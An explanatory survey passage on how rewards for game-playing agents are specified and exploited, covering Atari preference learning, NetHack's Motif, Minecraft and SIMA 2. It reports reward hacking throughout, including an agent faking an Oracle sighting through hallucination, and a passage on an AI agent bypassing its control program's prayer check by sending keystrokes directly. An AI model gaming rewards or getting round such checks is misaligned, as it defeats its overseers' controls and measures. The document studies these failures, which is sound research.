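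Comparisons also gave little information about how much more the divers were worth. In the preference formula, the size of a difference depends on how consistently people choose. If they pick the first clip 88 percent of the time, its sum should be 2 higher, and if they pick it 98 percent of the time, about 4 higher. But the synthetic oracle is always consistent, so it gives the same answer for 11 points against 10 as for 100 against 10. A reward model trained on those answers can learn the order of the clips but gets little information about how far apart they are.

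Overall, human comparisons worked less well than synthetic ones. They produced higher scores only in Beam Rider, and clearly lower scores in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 percent of the pairs, which made little difference in most games but clearly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

The human judges also had their own ideas about good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the player's character died, although the score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. When they tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a particular direction, they created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward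 pits", where the agent repeated useless behaviour.

### What happens when the comparisons stop

In another of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, and its rallies went on endlessly. An agent that plays almost at random loses nearly every point, so the early clips showed many lost points and few won ones, and the reward model learned only part of the goal.

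A reward model is also least reliable in situations that nobody has judged, and training tends to lead the agent into them. The model's errors there can go in either direction, but the agent avoids behaviour that the model underrates and repeats behaviour that it overrates. Suppose an agent can try 100 unfamiliar strategies, all worth 0, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most overrated strategy will have an average predicted value of about 2.5. If the best familiar strategy is correctly valued at 2, the agent will usually give it up for a worthless one.

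Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model from a completed run would avoid this problem. They froze the model from their best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the frozen model overrated.

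They attribute some of these exploits to the model giving rewards at slightly the wrong moment. Suppose a reward model gives a point when Joe stands next to the key, one step before he takes it. Every clip in which he walks up and takes the key still has the right total, so comparisons of such clips don't expose the error. But an agent could repeatedly step towards the key and back, collecting about 12 points in a 25-step clip without taking it.

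If people are still comparing clips, they can correct this error. Someone sees one clip of Joe taking the key, with a predicted total reward of 1, and another of him shuffling beside it, with a predicted total of 12. They choose the first. The model had given that choice a very low probability, so it incurs a large penalty, which quickly lowers the predicted reward for shuffling. If the model is frozen, shuffling keeps earning reward, as the laps of the lagoon did in CoastRunners.

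Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that continued feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. This seems right for Atari, where a bad policy harms nobody before it is corrected. In their runs with human comparisons, people labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between labelling sessions. Even with continued feedback, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes.

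Continued feedback also can't correct an error that people don't notice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to help people judge depth.

### The reward model that read the score

A reward model can predict rewards correctly while relying on the wrong features, and its accuracy on familiar play won't reveal this. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined what some learned rewards depended on. They taught networks to predict the points in Atari games by training them on the true rewards instead of human comparisons. This should be an easier task, since the training data contained no human mistakes.

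They then blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, blurring the ball had the largest effect, which makes sense because a point depends on whether the ball is about to hit a brick. In Seaquest, blurring the score display had the largest effect. The network could predict the reward by detecting that some pixels in that corner had changed, without recognising a fish or a submarine or reading the digits.

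The two networks differed because the games update their displays at slightly different times. Seaquest updates its display in the same step as the reward, so the change is visible in the images the network uses. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late for the change to appear in those images.

When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same but the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. They then trained PPO agents on the learned rewards and, for comparison, on the real ones:

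| Game and display | Score with the real reward | Score with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, display visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, display removed | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout, display visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, display removed | 259 | 90 |

The noisy reward still trained a Seaquest agent that played better than chance. Without the display, its score was 24 percent lower (540 rather than 712), but the score of the agent trained on the real reward was 47 percent lower, even though removing the display didn't affect that reward. The 24 percent drop is therefore weak evidence that the noise did much harm. Large errors in predicted reward may not matter if the best behaviour stays the same, as it does under potential-based shaping.

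Another of their examples would have failed more badly. In a small grid, the agent earns 1 point when it moves onto a goal square and covers it. The learned reward gave a point whenever no goal square was visible. During ordinary play the two rewards match, because the goal disappears only when the agent is standing on it. But if the grid contained an object that deleted the goal, the agent could earn its reward by going to that object instead. Osei's cleaning robot did something similar when it hid dirt under a rug.

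Blacking out the score avoids this problem, but the black patch has to be in the same place in the recordings and in the agent's own images. Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that a slight mismatch was enough to reduce scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### What each method asks of people

Demonstrations need a capable player, but they don't take long to record. At 15 steps a second, those for Private Eye last about 12 minutes and those for Q\*bert about 84, not counting the time the tester spent learning to play. Demonstrations are impractical when the agent's body is very different from a person's, and an agent that only imitates can't do much better than the player it copies.

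To compare clips, a person only has to recognise better play. *PrefO2O* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons, since people make relative judgements instead of specifying every action. However, each comparison conveys very little, so a person has to make many of them. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 an hour, at which 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. They found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

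A written reward takes no further human time once it is finished, and it can be used to score all 50 million steps. But its designer has to anticipate what the agent might do and find measurable quantities that capture the goal. OpenAI's researchers compared the two approaches by teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. They spent two hours writing a reward based on the robot's rotation, height and other measurements. They then spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, and got a backflip that they considered more elegant. This was one task, and the people judging the elegance had developed the comparison method, but a backflip is a good example of something that is easier to recognise than to define.

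Comparisons don't remove the designer's knowledge from the reward either, because the instructions for making them can supply it. In another robot task, the researchers told contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright. This instruction was such good reward shaping that human comparisons clearly outperformed synthetic ones, even though the synthetic ones were based on a reward with its own bonus for staying upright.

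Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviews written rewards and rewards learned from demonstrations, comparisons and language, and concludes that no solution is universal. The Atari results support this, since demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge but harmful in Enduro.

### Preference-based rewards since 2025

The procedure that Christiano and colleagues developed on Atari games and simulated robots is now best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), its name in language model training. Much recent research tries to learn more from each human judgement. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still describes collecting comparisons as a critical bottleneck.

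One way to save effort is to ask people only about informative pairs of clips. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and chose the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. This made learning worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing pairs at random. *OPRIDE* (2026) chooses pairs from a fixed collection of recorded play, looking for clips likely to lead to different amounts of future reward. Fifteen people with gaming experience compared clips from five Atari games, and in all five the method outperformed the other methods tested.

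When an agent learns from a fixed collection, people never see what the finished agent does. The same situation led to exploits in the Atari experiments. To limit the damage, OPRIDE changes the discount factor according to the variance in its estimates. This may make the agent rely less on doubtful predictions of distant reward, but people still can't see new exploits and correct them.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) lets an agent keep learning after people stop rating it. People rate the agent's behaviour while it plays, and the software converts the ratings into comparisons between clips and trains a separate reward model for each person. The software then combines these models' preferences by vote and trains a final reward model on the results, which replaces the human ratings.

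Voting removes most independent mistakes. If five models are each wrong about 10 percent of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about fewer than 1 percent. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that everyone makes. Five people looking at the robot hand from the same camera would all have thought it was holding the object.

*SP3O* (2026) removes the reward model and trains the policy directly on preferences between segments of play. The policy therefore has no frozen reward model to exploit, though the preferences can still be mistaken or miss something important. Other researchers keep the reward model and save human time by having a language model make the comparisons.

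## NetHack: a reward learned from a language model's preferences

The Atari reward models learned from a few thousand human comparisons. For NetHack, researchers had a language model make half a million comparisons and used them to learn a reward. Agents trained on that reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself.

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. The player explores about 50 levels of a dungeon that is different in every game, fights monsters, collects equipment, and has to bring the Amulet of Yendor back up to the surface. The final step, which players call *ascension*, wins the game. Death is permanent, so a player whose character dies starts again at the top of a new dungeon.

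A program can easily detect an ascension, so a reward of 1 for ascending and 0 for anything else would have the right optimum, but a beginner would learn nothing from it. According to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and people can need years to master NetHack. A player with a 90 percent chance of surviving each level would get through 50 levels in about one game in 194. If the way back up were just as dangerous, that player would win about one game in 38,000, and an untrained agent would do far worse.

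*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gave researchers a fast way to train agents on NetHack. Its best-known task uses the game's score as the reward, as Atari research had done.

### What the score pays for

NetHack gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. In 2021, a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, invited teams to write any kind of program that could win the game. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking.

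The organisers knew that the score was an imperfect substitute. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can, though the average in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. Winning usually brings a huge score, but a moderately high score is weak evidence that a player is close to winning. The best program scored more than 30,000 in about one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. It also reached dungeon level 10, with about 40 levels still to go, in about one in 20 of its Valkyrie games, but these were usually not the high-scoring ones.

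Ranking by the median made cautious play more attractive. Suppose a program can stay on the first level and score 3,000 every time, or go deeper and score 500 in 60 percent of games and 20,000 in the other 40 percent. Going deeper has a higher average, 8,300, but a median of only 500.

Some teams deliberately kept their characters near the top of the dungeon. The best neural entry, RAPH, and some others seem to have stayed on the first level. Weak characters are safer there and can still kill monsters, and RAPH's designers say most of the score comes from kills. But characters that don't explore tend to run out of food, and many of them starved. Some programs also quit a game after passing a set score. This saved time and barely affected their results, because more points in an already good game hardly change a median.

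In the scripted entries, people, not a training process, put the score ahead of the goal. Hambro and colleagues acknowledge that many teams did this and suggest that a future contest could instead measure achievements along the way, much like the checkpoints in Celeste.

### Why scripts beat neural networks

Scripted bots without neural networks took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH. The highest score by a scripted bot in a single game was about five times the highest by a neural bot.

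AutoAscend has hand-written strategies for exploring, fighting, eating and healing, and hand-written rules for switching between them. Fighting interrupts exploring when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts fighting. When the character is hungry, the bot looks for a fresh corpse to eat, then turns to stored rations. If the character is fainting from hunger and at least 500 turns have passed since its last prayer, it prays. An agent learning from the score would have to discover a rule like that from games in which it prayed too soon, where the mistake could have been made hundreds of actions earlier.

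Even RAPH relied on hand-written rules for most decisions, with a trained network taking control when a monster was near. Another team, KakaoBrain, trained its agents from scratch on 10 billion steps per policy, with separate agents and reward shaping for five of the characters. The neural entries improved on the best median from 2020 almost fivefold, but they had no simple way to use what people already know about the game.

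### How Motif turns messages into a reward

A language model has some of this knowledge because its training text includes descriptions of NetHack. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried having a language model play the game directly, but it made no progress. Their method, Motif, uses the language model only to judge events, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent plays the game.

NetHack prints a short message on 10 to 20 percent of its screens, such as "You find a hidden door." Klissarov and colleagues recorded games played by an agent trained on the score and drew 500,000 pairs of messages from them. They gave each pair to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They prompted it to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages, and choose the one more likely to mean progress, or neither. People would have needed about 667 hours to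 compare this many pairs at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed.

The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices, using the same preference formula as Christiano and colleagues but comparing single messages instead of clips. The reward model sees only the message, not the map or the character's health. Before passing its output to the agent, the software adjusts it:

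r = r_φ(m) / N³ if r_φ(m) is at least the median value, and 0 otherwise

Here r_φ(m) is the reward model's value for message m, and N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, including this time. A message worth 1 point at first is worth 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. Even if it appeared forever, it would earn only about 1.2 points in total, so the agent gains little from a loop like the one in CoastRunners. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops. The language model preferred messages about armour and weapons, and the agents kept trying to use these items although the software gave them no action for doing so.

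The median cut-off removes noise, but it also removes any penalty for bad behaviour. An agent that kicks a kitten gets zero reward, even though messages about doing so were among the lowest-rated.

Finally, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, using either the language model's reward alone or a weighted sum of that reward and the game's own. They kept the reward model frozen throughout. In the Atari experiments, freezing the reward model had led to persistent reward hacking.

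### Outscoring an agent trained on the score

The agent trained only on the language model's preferences got a higher game score than the agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards did better still. RND, the novelty bonus that had helped in Montezuma's Revenge, brought little improvement. A version of Motif that gave every message the same value also brought little improvement, so the benefit depended on the language model's preferences, not just on having messages to collect.

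The result is a little less surprising given that the researchers prompted the language model to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". The agent never received the score, but its reward was shaped by this description of what earns points. When the researchers removed that sentence from the prompt, the agent still played well but scored considerably less.

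Klissarov and colleagues think the reward works well because it often comes early. Its highest-rated messages included ones about opening a door, finding a hidden passage and moving a boulder. An agent trained on the score has to learn for itself that a door may lead to monsters and gold. The researchers compare their reward to a prediction of future return. Unlike potential-based shaping, though, their reward can change which policy is best.

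The agent trained on the score rushed down the dungeon for the points and gold on each new level, before it was strong enough to survive there. The agent trained on the language model's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both rewards together fought well and also went deeper, which earned it more points but meant it died sooner.

Each character starts with a pet that helps it fight. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 percent of games, because this earned points and left more monsters for the agent to kill. The agent trained on the language model's reward killed its pet in 33.4 percent of games on average, but the rate varied widely across training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

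Motif helped most with rarer rewards. When the only game reward was for reaching the third or fourth level, training on that reward alone never succeeded, and neither did RND, but Motif made substantial progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended up slightly behind it.

### Changing the reward by changing the prompt

The prompt is now part of the reward specification. To see how much control it gives, Klissarov and colleagues wrote three versions with different preferences and compared the resulting agents with one whose prompt expressed no preference:

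| What the prompt favoured | Effect on the agent | A message whose rank rose |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gold | 106% more gold | "You hear someone counting money." |
| Going down the dungeon | 17% more descents | "You find a hidden door." |
| Fighting | 150% more kills | "Really attack the little dog?" |

All three agents changed in the intended direction. But the message about counting money only describes a sound, so the agent could earn reward for it without finding any gold. The prompt that favoured fighting didn't mention pets, and the reward it produced began to encourage attacking them, though a person might have assumed that pets were an exception.

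Results also depend on the language model's knowledge. On the task of reaching the third level, success rose with the size of the Llama 2 model that made the comparisons. Another language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter, so its preferences would probably have been useless. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had some odd preferences. "It's a wall" was among the messages it preferred most, and it tended to prefer longer messages.

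### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov and colleagues also had agents look for the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in one branch of the dungeon. The game's software gave 50 points when the Oracle appeared next to the agent. Before Motif, no method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With both rewards combined, Motif succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Dharna and colleagues' account largely matches the original paper but gives the success rate as 40 percent.

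When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. It stayed alive for up to thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse. The character began to hallucinate, and the game drew monsters as other creatures.
3. It looked for another monster and stayed close without attacking, even if the monster attacked first.
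4. The monster's appearance kept changing. In one game it looked like a Yeti. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the agent had to leave the monster alive. Suppose a hallucinated monster takes one of 400 appearances at random each turn, and one of them is the Oracle. An agent that stays beside it for 200 turns has a 39 percent chance of seeing the Oracle, compared with about 1 percent for an agent that kills it after five turns.

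The specification failed because its test for success checked what the character next to the agent looked like on the screen. The screen normally shows who is really there, but not when the agent is hallucinating. Like Osei's cleaning robot, the agent earned its reward by changing how things looked instead of doing the task.

Neither reward produced this behaviour by itself in the experiments. Agents trained only on the 50 points for finding the Oracle made no meaningful progress. The language model's reward gave nothing for standing next to the Oracle, so an agent trained on it alone had no reason to wait beside a monster without fighting. But agents did learn from it to survive and kill monsters. Messages offering a corpse to eat also earned some of its highest rewards, which may be how the agent first came to hallucinate.

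Once that had happened, the reward for success was large enough to outweigh the language model's reward. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the game's reward by 10 and the language model's by 0.1, so one success was worth 500 points after weighting, as much as 5,000 new messages with an unweighted value of 1 each.

They call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to bad behaviour together. The term fits what happened in training, but it makes the two rewards sound equally at fault. Even without Motif, agents would have received the full reward for finding the Oracle if they found a hallucinated one. Agents trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because they hadn't learned to do anything useful, and an agent that explored better might have found the same trick. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that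 a more capable search can expose loopholes that weaker methods missed.

A small change to the prompt removed the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues asked the language model to comment on uncertainty, called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", and asked which showed more improvement towards the goal. The agent trained on the resulting reward learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. On the ordinary score task, the two prompts gave similar results.

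Rewording the prompt isn't a reliable fix, because nobody could have predicted from the two versions which one would lead to hallucinations. An agent could also still exploit the faulty test. The researchers therefore also tried a version of the task that counted a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Motif still found the Oracle, but less often than it had appeared to before.

### After Motif

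Motif's reward model is frozen after learning from messages that earlier, fairly weak agents saw, so a stronger agent may reach parts of the game that the data don't cover. At the level these agents reached, removing every pair with a message from a game that scored above 700 points had little effect on the new agent's score. Lowering the limit to 400 made the method fail, though by then only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained.

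Later methods collect the language model's judgements during training. Two of the methods in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) have the language model label single messages as helpful or unhelpful instead of comparing pairs. This needs only one judgement per message, but the labels don't show whether one helpful event matters more than another. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) also includes a NetHack prompt for learning rewards during training. Both papers kept Motif's instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, so the language model's judgements are still based on a goal that differs from winning.

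Researchers still train on the score but increasingly measure success in another way. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which develops skills written as code for language-model agents, uses the change in score as its reward. Its main measure of progress is one that *BALROG* derived from records of human games, because the score doesn't always match progress towards winning. Separating the reward from the measure of success, similar to what Booth and colleagues recommended, lets researchers see any gap between score and progress, though the agent still learns to pursue the score.

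### Language models that play the game themselves

By 2026, language models could play NetHack far better than the one Klissarov and colleagues had tried. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how agents improve through experience, describes two games played by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the earlier game, it dug down to dungeon level 11 with a character still at experience level 1. With 3 of 18 hit points left, it prayed for healing and died with a score of 576.

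Prayer heals a character only in serious trouble, and only if the character hasn't prayed recently. The agent's control program blocked risky prayers, but the agent had bypassed it by sending keystrokes directly to the game. A rule added afterwards required the agent to pray only through the program. In the later game, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, at 8 of 94 hit points, was fully healed, and scored 25,822. These are two selected games, not averages. Later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying. The higher score is more than twice the minimum score for an ascension, although the agent was only partway through the game.

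OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack by ascending on September 21, 2026. Kenny (2026) reports in a personal blog post, *An LLM Beat NetHack*, that it won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns on a public server. He believes it was the first recorded ascension by an agent based on a language model. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) also announce an ascension, at the software company Antithesis, in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*.

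Astra wrote the software connecting it to the game, including helper programs for tedious tasks and files that served as its memory. Kenny had expected that a person would need to carefully design this software. Astra could also consult outside information, including NetHack's source code. Kenny used a model that OpenAI had already trained, so he didn't have to design a reward for the many steps before a win. The character was a Valkyrie, one of the easier ones in the 2021 competition. One win in three attempts isn't enough to estimate how often Astra would succeed with other characters.

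## Minecraft and other open worlds: goals stated in words and judged by a model

NetHack's score is a poor measure of progress, and Minecraft has no score. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated 3D world made of blocks, and can dig, build, farm or fight in any order. A researcher who trains an agent there has to choose a goal before choosing a reward. A program can easily check some goals, such as getting a diamond. Others, such as building a house, are easy to put into words but need a person or a model to judge the result.

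### Twelve items on the way to a diamond

Getting a diamond takes a long chain of steps. The player breaks a tree for logs, makes planks and sticks from them, and builds a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe. The player uses that pickaxe to mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, then mines iron ore, smelts it, and makes an iron pickaxe, the weakest tool that can mine a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, which is 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

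MineRL, a research platform that held its first competition in 2019, rewards the agent the first time it obtains each of 12 items:

| Item | Reward | Item | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | Stone pickaxe | 32 |
| Planks | 2 | Furnace | 32 |
| Stick | 4 | Iron ore | 64 |
| Crafting table | 4 | Iron ingot | 128 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | Iron pickaxe | 256 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | Diamond | 1,024 |

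The rule that each item counts only once matters because a player can put a cobblestone down and mine it again. If every cobblestone earned 16 points, doing this 64 times would earn as many points as a diamond.

The agent needs every item on the list to reach the diamond, so the smaller rewards don't lead it away from the goal. It can earn 547 points without a diamond and 1,571 with one. The designers could write such a list only because they knew the game's recipes.

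Without the smaller rewards, the diamond would be far too distant to learn from. With a discount factor of 0.997, a 1,024-point reward 24,000 steps away is discounted to less than a billionth of a billionth of a point, while a log 30 seconds away counts for 0.16 points. The agent therefore learns the chain one item at a time.

### Diamonds with and without human recordings

DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human recordings or a prepared sequence of easier tasks, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 trained on the same 12 milestones but earned 1 point for each.

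DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. The agent then practises on sequences that the world model generates. The world model learns mostly by reconstructing the agent's observations, not by predicting rewards, so it can learn what happens when the agent hits a tree long before the agent has earned much reward.

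All the DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play. Several other strong algorithms reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond, so the milestone rewards alone were not enough.

The researchers also made blocks break faster. In the normal game, breaking a block can take about 60 steps of holding down the attack button. An agent that attacked with probability 0.9 at each step would manage 60 in a row only 0.18 percent of the time.

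Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it entirely on recordings. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, a survey of the field, puts these at 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI had collected them for an earlier agent called VPT. Training has three phases:

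1. The world model learns to predict the next images from the recorded actions.
2. The network learns to predict what a person would do in a given task and what reward would follow.
3. The agent practises inside the world model, trying to increase the predicted reward.

The first two phases learn from real recordings, but in the third the agent relies on a frozen reward model inside a frozen world model. In the Atari experiments, freezing the reward model led to reward hacking. An agent inside a world model could also exploit mistakes in the predicted images, such as a block turning into a diamond when seen from an odd angle.

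Several design choices make this less likely. The imagined sequences start from recorded situations, and the agent receives a penalty for moving too far from the policy it learned by imitation. The task description also can't influence the predicted images directly. Otherwise the world model might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find one, and then produce diamonds the agent had done nothing to reach.

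The learning rule also ignores how much better or worse than expected an action turned out, so an action that seems 100 points better counts no more than one that seems 1 point better. Hafner and colleagues chose this to give equal weight to tasks with different reward scales. It probably also limits the effect of a huge overestimate, although the update would still go in the wrong direction.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 did substantially better than VPT's offline agent while using a hundredth of the data. It still had a clear goal, because the recordings came with data that the reward model could use to learn when a player had obtained an item.

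### Building a house without a reward function

The BASALT competition, which Rohin Shah, Cody Wild and colleagues announced in 2021, had no reward function. Its four Minecraft tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's style. Entrants received plain-language descriptions of the tasks and recordings of people doing them.

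Minecraft records every block, so a program could have inspected whatever the agent built, but it was hard to specify which arrangements of blocks count as a good house. If the program gave points for planks, an enclosed space and a door, an agent could get full marks for a windowless box on top of a villager's crops. The designer could add rules about windows and crops, but the agent might then tear down a neighbour's house for its planks.

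Instead, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. The organisers combined these choices into a ranking. Researchers had used such comparisons to train a reward model for Atari games, but the organisers used them to grade finished agents. Entrants still had to decide how to train their agents.

### A language model that writes the reward

For simpler goals, a language model can write the reward function as a program. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for this. A second copy of GPT-4 checked the program, and a third studied ten failed attempts by the trained agent and suggested improvements.

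GPT-4 wrote two functions. One, called *sparse*, covers reaching the goal and serious failures such as dying. The other, called *dense*, covers progress along the way. Only their signs count:

R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

Here sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. GPT-4 therefore only had to classify events as good or bad, without setting the size of each reward.

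In one task, the agent started deep underground with an iron pickaxe and had to find diamond ore. The reward went through three revisions:

1. The original program rewarded movement, and the agent paced back and forth. GPT-4 changed it to reward visiting new places.
2. The agent kept dying in lava, despite an existing penalty for losing health. GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view.
3. The agent looked up or down so that it couldn't see the lava, which also stopped it from exploring. GPT-4 limited the angle of its view, and the agent learned to turn left or right and continue its search.

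Fixing the sizes of the rewards did not rule out pacing. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so earning 0.1 points at every step forever is worth 10 points, while finding the ore ends the attempt and earns at most 1.1. An agent that could collect the movement reward indefinitely would score higher by never finding ore, just as the boat in CoastRunners scored higher by not finishing the race.

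The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at this task and two others, in which the agent had to find and approach a tree or a cow on a grassy plain. All the trained agents started from a policy learned by imitation.

| Reward | Diamond ore | Tree | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| Success only | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Curiosity | 39.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
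| MineCLIP | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4's program | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

MineCLIP is a network that rates how well the images on the screen match a written goal. It was much less useful underground, where most places look alike. The agent rewarded only for success died in just 1.5 percent of its attempts to find ore, because it hardly moved.

The agent found ore in only 35.1 percent of attempts when it was trained with GPT-4's first attempt at a reward program, without the checking or the analysis of failures. This was lower than before the extra training. Checking the program raised the figure to 40.5 percent, and adding the analysis raised it to 45.2 percent. The check could catch mistakes such as a penalty for "magma", when the game's software called it "lava".

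Li and colleagues also improved several steps of the full diamond task, which raised the success rate in forests from 28.8 to 36.5 percent. They list DreamerV3's success rate as 0.01 percent, but call the comparison rough. It is very rough, because their agent had first imitated a program with hand-written controls, while DreamerV3 learned from scratch. Still, it suggests that finding a diamond at some point in training is much easier than finding one reliably.

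The reward program needs quite a lot of information from the game: the distance to each kind of block in view and the agent's health, position and inventory. The analysis covers only the last 32 steps of a failed attempt, so it can miss that an agent has been walking in circles for several minutes. GPT-4 would also have the same trouble as a person in writing a program that recognises a good house.

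### SIMA 2: programmed checks first

Many commercial games don't give outside software the information that Li and colleagues used. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays such games from the screen alone, using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, trained on recordings of people playing.

The SIMA Team then trained SIMA 2 with ordinary reinforcement learning, using programmed checks. Each task combined a saved position in a game, an instruction and a function that verified success. Some tasks also had shaping rewards. People suggested most of the tasks after exploring the games, and the team removed those that a person couldn't finish in time.

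In the team's tests in commercial games, a program checks the agent's success by reading messages on the screen, looking for particular colours, or examining the agent's key presses. In some tests, a message has to stay on the screen for several seconds, so that an agent is less likely to pass by accident.

Gemini did not judge success in this stage, which also excluded Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. The team kept ASKA out of training to test later whether the agent could learn a new game from Gemini's judgements.

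### Gemini as task setter and judge

In the later stage, which the team calls self-improvement, the agent plays ASKA without human demonstrations or programmed rewards:

1. One Gemini model looks at the game and gives the agent a task that seems achievable.
2. The agent attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, then tries more tasks.

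The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. Using a small set of recordings, the team adjusted the instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts. Its account of this calibration gives no rate of agreement.

Matching people's preferences between pairs of attempts would not be enough to show that 50 is the right threshold. Suppose people prefer attempt A to attempt B, and both are failures. Scores of 40 and 20 match their preference, but so do scores of 70 and 50, which would count both attempts as successes. To check the threshold, people would also have to say which attempts had succeeded. The team did collect such ratings for evaluating agents and calibrating reward models, but it says the scoring instructions were calibrated on pairs.

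To measure improvement, the team first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, opening a menu and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them at the start, and on all of them after several rounds of training. By then, its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

These scores came from the same Gemini judge that had supplied the reward, so they would also have risen if the agent had learned to produce videos that the judge overrated. The comparison with people is also flawed because the judge takes off points for unnecessary actions. A person who looks around on the way to the berries could score less than an agent that walks straight there, even if both gather them.

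Better evidence comes from a test in which people gave the agent instructions to see how far it could progress in ASKA. After training on tasks that Gemini set, the agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2. It couldn't have built the shelter just by making a video look convincing, so at least some of the improvement was real. The test shows that the agent had learned useful skills, but because a person chose the steps, it doesn't show that the agent could plan its own way through the game.

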